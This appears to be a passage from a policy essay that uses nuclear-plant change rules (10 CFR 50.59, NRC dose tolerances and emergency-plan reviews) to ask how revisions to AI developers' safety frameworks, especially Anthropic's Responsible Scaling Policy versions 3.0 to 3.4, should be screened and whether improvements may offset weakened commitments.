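Under NEI's guide, a plant may screen two changes together if one makes the other necessary, or if it is making both to solve a single design or operational problem. The guide's example appears to have been a pump upgrade that also requires a change to a support system such as cooling water. (In the 2016 draft, the example is a digital pump whose electronics need heating and air conditioning.) The plant must screen unrelated changes separately, even if it makes them at the same time.

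Linking the two changes makes sense for the pump because they are halves of one piece of work. Suppose the new pump runs hotter than the old one and would look less reliable if screened alone. The plant never runs it without the new cooling, which keeps it as reliable as the old pump. Accepting a less reliable pump because a better alarm is going in elsewhere is different, because the alarm does not prevent the loss of reliability.

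Linking therefore lets one change offset another, but only within narrow limits. Once a plant links two changes, they count as a single change, and the sentence on mixed effects applies to it. If the upgrade leaves the pump's function intact but takes the extra cooling water from a system that needs it for something else, the linked change still screens in.

A change is harder to judge when its good and bad effects fall on the same function and neither prevents the other. NEI's 2016 draft records a disagreement about such a change. New digital equipment is typically more reliable than what it replaces, and often tests itself and reports its own faults. But if a plant installs the same software in two backup systems, one error can disable both. NEI wanted screeners to judge whether the function ended up worse overall, taking account of features that make the equipment more dependable and so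 preserve the function of the system as a whole. A reviewer, who wanted to flag any new way for the function to fail, objected in the margin that the software itself was adverse and that its dependability affected only how adverse it was, which was a question for the evaluation.

The reviewer's reading is better for frameworks because it matches how Zhu's codebook treats mixed changes to a single commitment. NEI's reading would also make screening slower, because the screener would have much more to weigh. In the digital case, the screener would have to compare the benefit of fewer ordinary faults with a small new chance of losing both systems at once.

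Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, for example, the company must now disclose each redaction in a public Risk Report, but it can show the unredacted text to far fewer employees than before. Both changes affect the same safeguard against hiding too much, so a screener could reasonably link them, and together they might even improve it. But knowing where the redactions are doesn't reveal what they conceal, and fewer people are now in a position to object. On the reviewer's reading, the pair screens in, and evaluators can then consider whether 200 informed readers are enough.

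The second kind of link is easier to abuse, because a developer can describe a problem so broadly that almost any two commitments in a safety framework address it. In the opening example, the developer could say that the filter and the quarterly reports both address misuse. Linking them would not help the developer under the mixed-effects rule. The filter's function is to block dangerous requests, and the reports don't block any, so the linked change still includes an adverse effect and screens in.

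It would be different if the developer replaced the filter with a new one and could show that the new filter blocked everything the old one did. The two changes are interdependent, since the developer can retire the old filter only because the new one does the same job. The revision could then pass without using a gain in one function to offset a loss in another. The item-by-item rule therefore allows the details of a safeguard to change, as long as the screener compares what the old and new commitments require the developer to achieve.

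### Improvements can go first

When each change is screened separately, an improvement never has to come with a weakening. A plant that wants faster dampers can install them without an evaluation, and a developer that wants to publish quarterly reports can add that duty today. If the developer also wants to drop its filter, it can propose that separately for review, and it gains no advantage by combining the two changes.

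The package rule does give it one. The weights from the first section that favour the developer, 1 for the filter and 2 for reporting, show how.

| What the developer publishes | Package rule | Item-by-item rule |
|---|---|---|
| New reporting duty alone | +4, no flag | no flag |
| Removal of the filter alone | −3, flag | flag |
| Both in one revision | −3 + 4 = +1, no flag | flag |

If the developer adds the reports in January and drops the filter in March, the package rule flags the March revision. If it waits and does both in March, the rule flags nothing. The final framework is the same either way, but the public gets fewer reports in the second case. A developer that expects to weaken a commitment later therefore has a reason to delay improvements until they can offset it. Under the item-by-item rule, someone reviews the loss of the filter whatever the timing, so delaying the reports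 doesn't avoid a review.

Developers sometimes publish improvements separately, as Anthropic did with version 3.2. The duty to publish Risk Reports also did not require Anthropic to drop its affirmative case in the same document. Anthropic could have added the reports first and left the rest of version 3.0 for review.

The nuclear rule lets improvements through without full review, with one exception. A reactor has three physical barriers between its fuel and the outside world: the cladding around the fuel, the boundary of the cooling system and the containment building. Any change to the design limits for these barriers screens in, whether it tightens or loosens them, because the regulation requires approval for a change that would "exceed or alter" such a limit. A similar rule might suit the capability thresholds in a safety framework. If every change to a threshold needed review, screeners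 would not first have to decide whether a rewrite like the one in Anthropic's version 3.3 weakened it.

Once a developer adopts an improvement, it becomes part of the baseline. If a plant updates its safety analysis to reflect faster dampers, a later change that raises the calculated dose again will screen in, even if the dose is no higher than before the update. Similarly, a developer that tries quarterly reporting for a year and finds it useless will need a review to drop it. Some developers may respond by publishing reports without committing to them. An explicit trial period would mostly solve this problem, because a one-year commitment that expires on schedule has not been weakened.

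### Improvements offered only as part of a bargain

A developer may reply that it will not add the reports unless it can drop the filter. Perhaps the same staff would have to do both jobs, or the board agreed to the new duty only in exchange for dropping an old one. Judging the two changes separately would then leave the public with the filter but no reports, and a rule that allowed offsetting might have produced a better framework.

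This reply would be stronger if a flag blocked the revision, but a flag only sends the bargain to a reviewer, who may decide it is a good one. At a nuclear plant, the operator does the first review. It writes the evaluation itself and needs the NRC's approval only if the change meets one of the criteria. A developer that believes in its bargain should be able to explain in writing why the reports are worth more than the filter.

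A bargain also does not make two changes interdependent in NEI's sense, which requires that one change "necessitates" the other. A hotter pump needs more cooling regardless of what anyone wants. But the reports depend on removing the filter only because the developer has made that its condition. If a shared budget or an internal deal counted as a link, a developer could link any two changes it liked.

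Some improvements may still be lost. NEI's 2000 guide reports that, under the rule as it stood before 1999, plants withdrew some beneficial changes after finding they would have to apply for a licence amendment. NEI gives no figures, and it had an interest in a looser rule, but the account is plausible. The amendment process, which came well after screening, put the plants off. In response, the NRC allowed minimal increases at the evaluation stage and clarified which changes needed an evaluation, but a change with mixed effects still screened in.

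AI developers could refuse screening altogether, because most of what they promise in their frameworks is still voluntary, whereas nuclear plants cannot opt out of 50.59. If a flag led to months of delay, companies might stop cooperating with whoever raised it, or might write frameworks with so few firm commitments that little was left to weaken. The case for strict screening is therefore much stronger when the review that follows is quick and its outcome isn't decided in advance.

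### Too many flags

The other common complaint is that the rule flags too much. The size of a weakening does not matter at screening, so the rule would flag a diesel generator that started in 12.1 seconds just as it would one that started in 20. Since nearly every real framework revision weakens something, a reviewer would learn almost nothing from a flag on the revision as a whole.

The nuclear industry raised the same complaint while the NRC was preparing to endorse the industry's guide. The dispute was over what should count as a design function. In its draft *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59, Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2000), the NRC asked for comments on the definition that NEI wanted to use for screening. NEI argued that a change that did not affect the functions credited in the safety analyses could not meet the criteria for requiring prior approval, and that plants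 should not spend resources on evaluating and reporting it. The guide thus limits the number of evaluations by narrowing what a screener has to protect, without letting improvements cancel adverse effects.

A developer could do the same by listing the commitments on which its case for safety depends. The item-by-item rule would then apply only to those, and not to, say, a change in a committee's name. The developer might leave out commitments it expected to loosen, so it would have to draw up the list before it knew what it wanted to revise, and removing a commitment from the list would have to count as a weakening.

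Even without such a list, the flags are more useful than the complaint suggests, because the screener attaches each one to a particular commitment. A reviewer of Meta's 2026 revision who followed NEI's advice to focus on adverse effects could set aside the 70 strengthened and new commitments that Zhu counted and start with the 11 changes on the weakening side. These include the new release rule for high-risk models, and some of the other ten might take only a minute to dismiss.

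## Giving limited credit at a later review, as nuclear evaluation does

When a change at a nuclear plant screens in, the plant's engineers evaluate it and may show that its adverse effect is small enough to accept. Someone who opposes netting at screening could still give offsets some credit during this evaluation, provided the credit is limited and an independent judge decides anything beyond the limit. This is an attractive middle position for AI frameworks. A developer that replaced its filter with quarterly reports could ask for the reports to be considered, but only after someone had noticed the filter's removal.

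Nuclear evaluators give offsets less credit than this suggests. They are lenient mainly towards small harms and harms that the plant's operator can show are tolerable in themselves.

### The eight criteria

The evaluation criteria come from *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999), the notice in which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the revised 50.59 and explained its reasons.

| A change needs approval if it would | Tolerance |
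|---|---|
| Make an accident in the safety analysis more frequent | Minimal increase |
| Make important equipment more likely to malfunction | Minimal increase |
| Raise the radiation dose from an accident in the analysis | Minimal increase |
| Raise the radiation dose from a malfunction in the analysis | Minimal increase |
| Make a new type of accident possible | None |
| Make a malfunction with a new result possible | None |
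| Exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material | None |
| Depart from the method of calculation used in the safety analysis | None, though some changes of method do not count as departures |

This amounts to the item-by-item rule with some tolerance added. For each criterion k, let eₖ be the harm that the change does under that criterion, and mₖ the harm that the rule tolerates:

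> seek approval if eₖ > mₖ for at least one k

The test can therefore require approval for a change that reduces expected harm. If a change halves the frequency of an accident and raises its dose by a quarter, the expected dose falls by more than a third. The change may well be worth making, but the plant's operator has to make that case to the NRC in an application to amend its licence, and cannot approve the change on its own.

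### What counts as minimal

Before 1999, a plant needed approval if the probability or consequences of an accident "may be increased". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission concluded that reading this strictly, to cover any increase at all, had burdened the industry without clearly improving safety. It could tolerate minimal increases because its reviewers, when licensing the plants, had sorted accidents into broad classes of frequency and set dose limits cautiously. A slight rise in frequency or dose would not have changed their decision.

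The Commission did not set a number for a "minimal" increase in accident frequency or the likelihood of equipment malfunctions. Engineers need not count an effect as an increase if it is so small or uncertain that they cannot reasonably conclude that the likelihood has risen. An increase is more than minimal if it moves an accident into a more frequent class, but staying in the same class is not enough to pass, because the classes are wide. Several commenters found the standard vague and asked for figures. The Commission said it might develop more quantitative guidance later.

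The Commission was much firmer about changes that would "invalidate specific commitments made for redundancy, diversity, separation" or similar design features. A plant's operator needs approval for any such change. Redundancy means having spare equipment that can do the same job. Diversity means using different kinds of equipment, so that one flaw cannot disable them all, and separation means keeping equipment apart, so that one fire or flood cannot. The Commission treats the loss of such a commitment as more than a minimal increase in the likelihood of malfunction, without requiring a calculation. An operator that has committed to two independent pumps therefore needs approval to remove one, even if it has made the other much more reliable.

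This is the part of the 1999 notice that AI developers could borrow most directly. Suppose a developer promises to filter dangerous requests and to monitor accounts for signs of misuse, then improves the filter and drops the monitoring. The new arrangement may let through fewer dangerous answers than the old one in every test the company runs. But the tests contain only the attacks the testers thought of, and the monitoring was there partly to catch the others. A better filter does not replace an independent second check, and a reviewer can see, without estimating any probabilities, that the check has been removed.

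### Where an offset can count

Two effects can cancel within a single criterion because they act on the same quantity. Suppose a linked change at a plant increases the radioactive material released in an accident but also filters the air better. Engineers calculate one dose for that accident, and the better filtering lowers it. This is a narrow form of netting, since the gain and the loss both concern the same people's exposure in the same accident.

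The Commission was wary of even this much because it had worried that if a plant put several changes into one evaluation, some could offset others and the whole set would escape approval. It explained that the final rule relieved much of that worry, partly by controlling calculation methods separately from equipment. Without that separation, a plant could adopt a more generous calculation method and then use it to justify an equipment change.

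One of the NRC's examples is a calculation of how well pipes would withstand an earthquake. A plant wants to raise its assumed damping, which represents how quickly the shaking dies away, from 0.5% to 2%. This lowers the calculated stresses although the pipes are unchanged, so the plant needs approval. It could change the method without approval only if the results were essentially the same or closer to the limit, or if the NRC had already approved the new method for that use.

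A developer could use the equivalent trick in a safety framework by replacing a test for dangerous capabilities in the same revision that loosens a safeguard. If models score lower on the new test, the developer can say that the remaining safeguards are adequate. An evaluator should run both tests on the same model before giving the developer any credit for the lower score.

Most of the leniency in nuclear evaluation does not depend on offsets. In another of the Commission's examples, a cooling system supplies 400 gallons of water a minute, with 100 going to the seals on the reactor's coolant pumps and 300 to heat exchangers that remove heat after shutdown. New seals need 25 gallons a minute more, so the plant takes that water from the heat exchangers. Under the criterion on barriers, it may do this without approval because its analysis shows that the heat exchangers can still do their job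 within the required limits with 275 gallons a minute. The improved supply to the seals plays no part in that finding, and it could not have made up for the loss if the heat exchangers had needed all 300 gallons.

The same applies to the hypothetical developer that lengthens its promised retesting interval from six months to seven. When evaluated, it could show that its models' dangerous abilities had never changed much in a month. That would be a reason to accept the longer interval even if the company had improved nothing else, because a developer with good evidence that a weakening is harmless does not need an offset.

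### A tenth of the remaining gap

For radiation doses, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did define "minimal" with a number. If D is the calculated dose from an accident and L is the limit in the regulations, a plant may raise the dose without approval by up to

> 0.1 × (L − D)

The permitted increase therefore shrinks as the dose approaches the limit. For some accidents, the NRC's review plan also sets a lower guideline value, which the new dose may not exceed. Some commenters wanted the rule to allow an increase of 20% of the gap, and others wanted it to allow any increase up to the limit. The Commission refused the second request because plants could then have made large changes without the Commission checking them first.

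Its own worked examples, with doses in rem (a unit of radiation dose), show how the rule operates.

| Accident and where the dose falls | Limit | Old dose | New dose | Permitted rise | Approval needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel handling, thyroid dose at the site boundary | 300 | 50 | 70 | 25 | No |
| Fuel handling, thyroid dose at the site boundary | 300 | 25 | 65 | 27.5 | Yes |
| Loss of coolant, operators in the control room | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | 0.1 | Yes |

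The guideline for the fuel-handling accident is 75 rem, and both fuel-handling changes keep the dose below it. The plant that ends at 65 rem still needs approval, while the one that ends at 70 rem does not, because the need for approval depends on the size of the increase as well as the final dose.

A plant can make more than one change, though. Each may use up a tenth of the remaining gap, so after n changes of the largest permitted size, 0.9ⁿ of the original gap is left. The control room example, starting from 4 rem, then develops as follows.

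| Successive changes | Share of the gap left | Dose to operators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 4.10 |
| 3 | 73% | 4.27 |
| 7 | 48% | 4.52 |
| 22 | 10% | 4.90 |

After seven changes, the operators' dose has passed 4.5 rem, a level that would have needed approval if reached in a single step. The dose can never reach the limit this way, because each change can close only a tenth of the remaining gap. Where there is a lower guideline, the dose must stop rising much sooner. A plant that starts at 25 rem for the fuel-handling accident could reach 65 rem in two steps, but it must stop at 75 rem, with 82% of the original gap to the limit still left.

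The Commission's proposed rule would have made plants describe, in each update of the safety analysis report, how every change had affected the probability and consequences of accidents, so that NRC staff could follow the cumulative effect. Many commenters called this burdensome and unnecessary, and the Commission agreed and dropped the requirement. Plants must still keep the safety analysis up to date, judge each new change against the plant as it now is, and send the NRC a summary report at least every 24 months. None of these duties sets a separate limit on the total of past increases, and the fixed dose limits are the main constraint.

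A safety framework would need such a limit even more. Suppose a reviewer treated any 10% increase in the retesting interval as minimal, with no upper bound. Seven such increases would stretch six months to almost twelve. Anthropic revised version 3 of its policy four times in the first five months. At that pace, a developer could make seven revisions in about nine months. Each revision would look harmless compared with the previous one, so the reviewer would also have to compare the current commitment with the original.

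The dose formula also gives a plant little credit for past improvements. For an accident with a limit of 300 rem and no lower guideline, a plant with a calculated dose of 100 rem may add up to 20 rem without approval. If it first improves its equipment and lowers the dose to 50 rem, it may add up to 25. The 50 rem improvement raises the allowed increase by only 5 rem, a tenth of the improvement, and the plant would need approval to return to 100. Commenters complained about this effect, but it prevents a plant from accumulating improvements and later using them to offset one large weakening.

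### Temporary measures and their side effects

Plants use compensatory measures when equipment has degraded and has not yet been repaired. NEI's guide has separate guidance on applying 50.59 to these measures, so a plant must check each one as a change in its own right. Engineers cannot assume that a measure is safe just because it is meant to protect the plant.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) illustrates why with a permanent improvement. It required plants to be able to cope with a total loss of AC power. A plant might do so by connecting an extra diesel generator, built to ordinary commercial standards, to the electrical distribution points that serve its safety equipment. The generator adds a source of power, but connecting it could make those distribution points more likely to fail. The plant therefore has to evaluate the connection, even though it is adding the generator to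 meet an NRC safety requirement.

An AI developer might face something similar if its filter failed for two weeks and it asked staff to read the suspicious requests instead. This could stop many dangerous answers, but it would also show instructions for making weapons to people who had never needed to see them, and a tired team would miss things a program would catch. A reviewer would have to weigh those effects before crediting the measure with any protection.

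Temporary measures are still a poor precedent for permanent offsets. Staff who read requests serve the same function as the filter until it works again, whereas quarterly reports serve a different function and the filter is never restored. Temporary arrangements can also become permanent. A plant may take equipment out of service for maintenance without a 50.59 evaluation, but the Commission noted that a prolonged absence has the same effect as removing the equipment.

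### Weighing total risk

The NRC does have a way to consider a plant's risk as a whole. Regulatory Guide 1.174 covers the use of probabilistic risk assessment, in which analysts estimate how often each sequence of failures would occur and add up the results. The guide gives values for changes in core damage frequency, the expected rate of accidents that damage the reactor core, and in large early release frequency, the expected rate of accidents that release a large amount of radioactive material before people nearby could get to safety.

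Both figures are totals, so improvements and weakenings offset each other automatically. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pipe breaks would damage a plant's core 10 times in a million years of operation and power failures would do so 30 times. A change that raises the number for pipe breaks to 15 and lowers the number for power failures to 22 reduces the total from 40 to 37, so the plant is safer by that measure. But if the change made pipe breaks themselves 50% more common, the plant would almost certainly need approval under the first of the eight criteria, whatever happened to power failures.

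When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rewrote 50.59, some commenters asked it to let plants use the guide's values to show that an increase was minimal. The Commission declined. It had written the guide for changes that its own staff would review and approve. The guide also covers accidents more severe than a plant is designed to withstand, and 50.59 does not, so the Commission thought it would have to change the rule more fundamentally before plants could use calculations based on the guide. As a result, companies could argue from total risk only when someone outside the company would check the argument.

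That arrangement makes sense because a total can hide where the risk lies. Ten improvements that each prevent one core-damage accident per million years would outweigh a single change that adds nine. The plant would look slightly safer, but much more would depend on the estimate for one kind of accident. If that estimate were too low by a factor of three, the ten improvements would no longer offset the added risk. A reviewer can ask how the analysts arrived at the figure and refuse the trade if the answer is weak.

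The NRC's 2026 proposal would let plants use such totals in their own evaluations, but only under the criteria on accident frequency and equipment malfunction. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the method would be optional and that plants using it would also have to consider safety margins and defence in depth (independent layers of protection). The agency's chairman hoped to have a final rule before the Commission around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The proposal was probably still pending in the autumn, when ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* described a different rule as the first major reactor change completed under the president's order.

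If the proposal is adopted, supporters of netting will have a better nuclear precedent than they have now. But the plants would be netting a single kind of harm, measured in a unit that they and their regulator both use, and the added conditions would still give the separate layers some protection.

### Emergency plans as a closer comparison

A nuclear plant's emergency plan resembles an AI safety framework more than a pump or a pipe does, because it consists largely of written promises about who will do what, and how quickly. Operators change these plans under a different rule, 10 CFR 50.54(q), which requires them to get the NRC's approval before making any change that would reduce a plan's effectiveness.

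The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidance on Making Changes to Emergency Plans for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2015), a draft revision of an earlier guide, explains that the plant compares the commitment in its approved plan with the commitment after the change and answers yes or no to whether the change reduces it. "There are no degrees of reduction," the staff wrote, so a plant cannot excuse a reduction as minor. This is stricter than the minimal-increase standard for equipment.

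In one of the guide's examples, a plant has an on-site fire department with qualified firefighters on duty at all hours. The plant wants to replace these firefighters with a brigade of workers who have other duties during their shift, supported by a fire department farther away. The outside department offsets part of the loss, since it would help put out a fire. But according to the plant's own analysis, fighting a fire would take longer under the new arrangement, so the change reduces effectiveness and needs approval.

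Another plant wants to remove two positions that support its fire brigade. It reanalyses its staffing and finds that the remaining people can still carry out every emergency function in the plan. The plant may make the change without approval, even though it now commits to fewer staff. Neither plant could have justified its change by promising better press briefings, because the test is whether people can still do the jobs assigned to them in the plan.

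The guide also covers companies that think they no longer need a commitment. Four reactors shut down permanently in 2013, and some of their owners cut back their emergency plans because they assumed a closed plant no longer needed the old commitments. The NRC called these changes improper. The owners may have been right that the danger had fallen, but they should have compared the new plan with the approved one and then asked for permission. The staff explained that it isn't acceptable for a company to decide that a commitment is no longer necessary and then measure the new plan against that decision.

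Anthropic's argument that pausing alone might only help less careful rivals has a similar form. Under the NRC's approach to emergency plans, it would be a reason to approve the change, but it wouldn't affect whether the change weakened the commitment.

By the same comparison, Anthropic's Risk Reports could earn some credit in version 3.0. They replace part of the affirmative case that the company dropped, but they do not oblige it to show that it has reduced the risks to acceptable levels. An evaluator could fairly call this a weakening, though a smaller one than publishing no document at all. The reports would earn no credit against any weakening of the duty to pause, because publishing an assessment does not stop anyone from training a model.

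Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff can still approve a change after a finding that it reduces the emergency plan's effectiveness. They may disagree that there is a reduction, or they may agree and still be satisfied that the plant could protect people in an emergency. At this stage, reviewers can properly consider everything, including improvements elsewhere in the plan.

### What AI frameworks lack

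No one has the NRC's role for an AI safety framework. Nuclear plants write their own evaluations, but the NRC inspects them and can refuse an amendment. If it finds that a plant's emergency preparations no longer give reasonable assurance of adequate protection, and the plant does not correct them within four months, the Commission decides whether to shut the plant down or take other action. Neither SB 53 nor the EU's Code of Practice makes a developer wait for approval before revising its framework, and an outside reviewer such as METR cannot refuse a revision. A developer that evaluated its own offsets today would therefore also make the final decision about them.

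Developers and outsiders also lack a shared measure of risk. The dose rule works because a plant has a calculated dose, a limit fixed by regulation and a calculation method that it cannot freely change. An evaluator who wanted to allow a developer 10% of the gap between its current risk and the maximum permitted would have no agreed figure for either. Frameworks do contain some numbers, such as Anthropic's threshold of a doubling in the pace of AI progress. But that threshold describes what a model can do, and two developers whose models both reached it could pose very different risks.

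The tolerance for minimal increases is even harder to apply to AI. The NRC could accept a small rise in risk because it had reviewed each plant's design and knew that its limits were cautious. Nobody has shown that an AI developer's safeguards have a comparable margin. If they have none, even a change that looks minimal could make them inadequate.

Reactors also stay much the same between changes, so engineers can compare the plant before and after each one. AI models improve even when the developer's framework does not change, so a filter that was adequate for last year's model may be inadequate for this year's. An evaluation that covered only what a revision changed would miss this.

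Finally, most of the accidents in a plant's safety analysis happen by chance, whereas a person trying to misuse a model chooses the method. Averaging makes some sense for pipe breaks and power failures, because neither becomes more common when the plant guards better against the other. But if a developer strengthens its defences against weight theft and weakens its filter, someone who wants help with a weapon will go through the filter, and the better security will do little to stop them.

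## Judging the revision as a whole

Nuclear reviewers first consider what a change makes worse, whereas Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, would first consider whether the new policy is better than the old one. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he asks people to judge changes on their merits, without strongly presuming that loosening a commitment is bad in itself. He wants good policies to be hard to change for bad reasons, but he sees no value in making every policy hard to change.

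Karnofsky thinks version 3.0 will reduce risk more than version 2.2 did. He argues that some old requirements distorted the company's safety work, that a company pausing alone may not make the world safer, and that a trigger with burdensome consequences gives a company reason to deny that a model has reached it.

### Requirements that distorted safety work

Karnofsky credits the old policy with Anthropic's filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Building them took work from many teams with different managers and priorities, and he believes the work would have stalled without a public goal that everyone in the company knew about. He is less sure that the policy helped security. Anthropic concentrated on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave its systems, which make it harder to copy a model's weights. He worries that this drew effort away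 from duller work that would have protected against more kinds of attack.

The problem grew with the next tier of safeguards. People generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed theft once a model reached CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that a model would reach one of these thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such protection in time without a pause, or something close to one, that might last for years. Staff could try approaches that were unlikely to work, or they could improve security step by step and hope that no model reached either threshold. He concludes that goals motivate work best when they are ambitious but achievable.

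This account comes from an insider defending his own rewrite, but one of the rewrite's harshest critics agrees with part of it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, commented under Karnofsky's post that he had repeatedly told Anthropic staff that they could not achieve state-level security, and that the company would change the standard before having to meet it. The company's own evidence is weaker, because Anthropic's announcement quotes RAND's view that Level 5 security is "currently not possible", but the standard that version 2.2 required for AI R&D-5 corresponds to Level 4.

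If the target was out of reach, Anthropic had good reason to replace it. That reason doesn't apply to requirements the company could meet. The affirmative case required at AI R&D-4 was a document, and Anthropic was already doing much of the work for it voluntarily. Retesting after a fourfold rise in effective compute was also feasible.

### Pausing alone

In version 3.0, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company says that this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. On this view, a pause lowers total risk only if

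> a > b

where a is the risk the company avoids by pausing and b is the extra risk that arises because its rivals gain ground. Nobody has measured either.

Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would persuade anyone else to slow down. He describes a wide "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that its model is safe but cannot convince others that it is dangerous. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after paying for a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thinks a company that paused in this zone would look alarmist, while its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He accepts that pausing alone could be right in some circumstances and has written a private document about them. He objects to promising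 it in advance because he doubts he could specify those circumstances well.

Anthropic's conduct since then partly tests his argument. On 30 November 2026 the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed the early training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, he said that no safety incident had prompted the delay, and that it had helped the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Those repairs have some value whatever rivals do, so a short pause by one company can reduce risk even if no one else stops. However, Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as saying that holding back models had led to "costly delays".

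Amodei also introduced a 14-day wait before Anthropic may use a new frontier model to improve later ones, though he recommended 60 to 90 days. This suggests that Anthropic saw some value in acting alone but also saw drawbacks to a longer wait. Extending the wait to 60 days would add about six weeks, far less than the years that Karnofsky feared. His argument is stronger against an open-ended duty to pause than against a duty to pause briefly.

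The size of b is also in dispute. Amodei hopes that Anthropic can lead other companies to copy its good practices by showing that they attract staff and customers. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company can do this from second place, and says that Amodei admits it. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic would lose less influence by falling behind than its policy assumes.

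Even if Anthropic is right about pauses, the argument applies only to commitments that would slow it down relative to its rivals. Anthropic could put the burden of proof on itself, or publish an affirmative case, without slowing down much.

### Costly triggers

Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5 could have forced Anthropic to pause unilaterally. Karnofsky says he felt enormous pressure to find that the company's models lacked the relevant abilities, or that its safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but he didn't want it to keep working under that pressure.

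The incentive is plausible. A trigger protects the public only if the company is willing to say when a model has reached it, and the company becomes less willing as the consequences become more severe. Lighter consequences are only one remedy, though. Anthropic could have kept the consequences and let an outside body decide whether a model had reached the trigger, but Version 3.0 leaves that decision with the company.

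Anthropic rewrote its automated-research threshold in April 2026 and again in July. In the changelog to version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company says that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". If the consequences of crossing a threshold had been the main obstacle to clear judgements, Anthropic should have found its thresholds easier to apply after February 2026. Much of the difficulty seems to have come from defining the danger. Some pressure to avoid a clear judgement may also remain, because a model that crosses the threshold can still trigger external review and, in certain circumstances, a delay.

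A better test of Karnofsky's claim about incentives may come soon. According to The Straits Times, METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, which is close to one of the two speeds that version 3.4 requires for a crossing. If Karnofsky is right, Anthropic should now be more willing to announce a crossing than it would have been under version 2.2.

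### Correcting a commitment or offsetting it

Karnofsky's three arguments all concern faults in the old commitments. If a developer drops a commitment because it does no good, or does harm, it is correcting its framework and doesn't need an offset. When a developer does offer an offset, it concedes that it is giving up something worth having.

If the developer in the opening example finds that its filter blocks thousands of harmless homework questions and almost no dangerous requests, it could reasonably drop the filter without promising any reports. If the filter does stop dangerous requests, the developer has to show that the reports make up for losing it. A reviewer can find out which argument a developer is making by asking whether it would defend the change without any offsetting improvement.

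Karnofsky would defend dropping the duty to pause on those terms. He says he never thought unilateral commitments of this kind were a good idea, and that he is excited about the new policy rather than resigned to it. But Williams and Freund call the additions compensation, which makes sense only if the old commitments had some value. The two defences can't both be wholly right about the same commitment, so a reviewer has to judge each commitment separately.

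| Old commitment | Case for correcting it | What may remain to offset |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to pause | Pausing alone might raise total risk, and the trigger distorted judgement | The pauses that would have helped |
| Security against state-level theft | Anthropic could not achieve it in time | A lower binding standard that it could have met |
| Safeguards specified in advance | Nobody yet knows enough to write a useful list | Little, since Anthropic had left most of the list blank |
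| Affirmative case at AI R&D-4 | None of the three arguments fits it well | Nearly all of it |

A correction can still harm people who relied on the old commitment. Habryka says some people working on AI safety made bad strategic decisions because they believed Anthropic could keep its weights safe from governments. If Anthropic could never have met that standard, those people would have benefited from learning this sooner, which is a reason to correct a bad commitment early and in public.

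The distinction between correcting and offsetting matters when a reviewer evaluates a revision, but a screener can ignore it. Both kinds of change bind the developer less than before, so dᵢ is negative and the item-by-item rule flags the revision. The reviewer can then accept a correction on good evidence. This is close to what Karnofsky asks for. He wants revisions to face significant scrutiny of their merits and some friction, though less than version 3.0 faced in the roughly one year it took to get through the company. He mainly objects to people who treat any loosening as dishonourable. A public list of weakened commitments could encourage them, even if the screener meant each flag only as a request for review.

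### Whether the additions needed the losses

Anthropic could in principle have added the Roadmap and Risk Reports and left its old commitments alone. Karnofsky replies that the Roadmap was incompatible with version 2.2. Safety teams need to know what to work on first, and the old policy had them prioritize whatever would make risk very low, while the Roadmap has them prioritize goals they can reach. This is a stronger reason to treat the changes as linked than a shared budget would be, because keeping both policies would give the same people contradictory instructions.

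But it applies only to the Roadmap and the requirements that competed with it. Karnofsky concedes that Risk Reports conflicted less with the old policy. He says he would not have enjoyed writing them under it, because the writers would constantly have had to argue that models were below the thresholds or that safeguards met the requirements. Yet Anthropic published an early version, a report on its ASL-3 safeguards, in May 2025, while the old policy was in force. In its announcement, Anthropic calls that report useful inside the company and for explaining risks to the public.

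Even a genuine link would not have cleared the revision under NEI's guide, because of its adverse effects.

### Three options for Anthropic

Williams and Freund describe three ways Anthropic could have handled its duty to pause. It could have kept the duty and paused whenever its safeguards were not ready, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the duty and used the escape clause to continue anyway, which would have given it a reason to argue that its models added little to the risk even when they added a lot. Or it could have dropped the duty openly, explained why, and introduced other measures. They prefer the third option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't follow.

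But their preferred option both drops the duty openly and adds improvements elsewhere. A company that dropped the duty, explained why and added nothing would have been just as honest. The argument from honesty therefore supports correcting the commitment in public, but not treating those improvements as an excuse for weakening it.

Anthropic also had other options. It could have kept a duty to pause for a fixed number of weeks, or kept the escape clause and let someone outside the company decide when it applied. Williams and Freund suggest further commitments that it could have made with fairly little sacrifice, such as minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals and board approval before it deploys models above a certain level of capability. These alternatives make the bundle Anthropic chose look less inevitable.

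Williams and Freund judge that the Risk Reports and the Roadmap "help compensate for the changes". Their case rests mainly on the Risk Reports, because no other leading developer gives a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed. By their own account, as the word "help" implies, the additions recover only part of the loss. They also think that dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that a report admitting such a risk would not provoke the reaction that a broken promise to pause would have.

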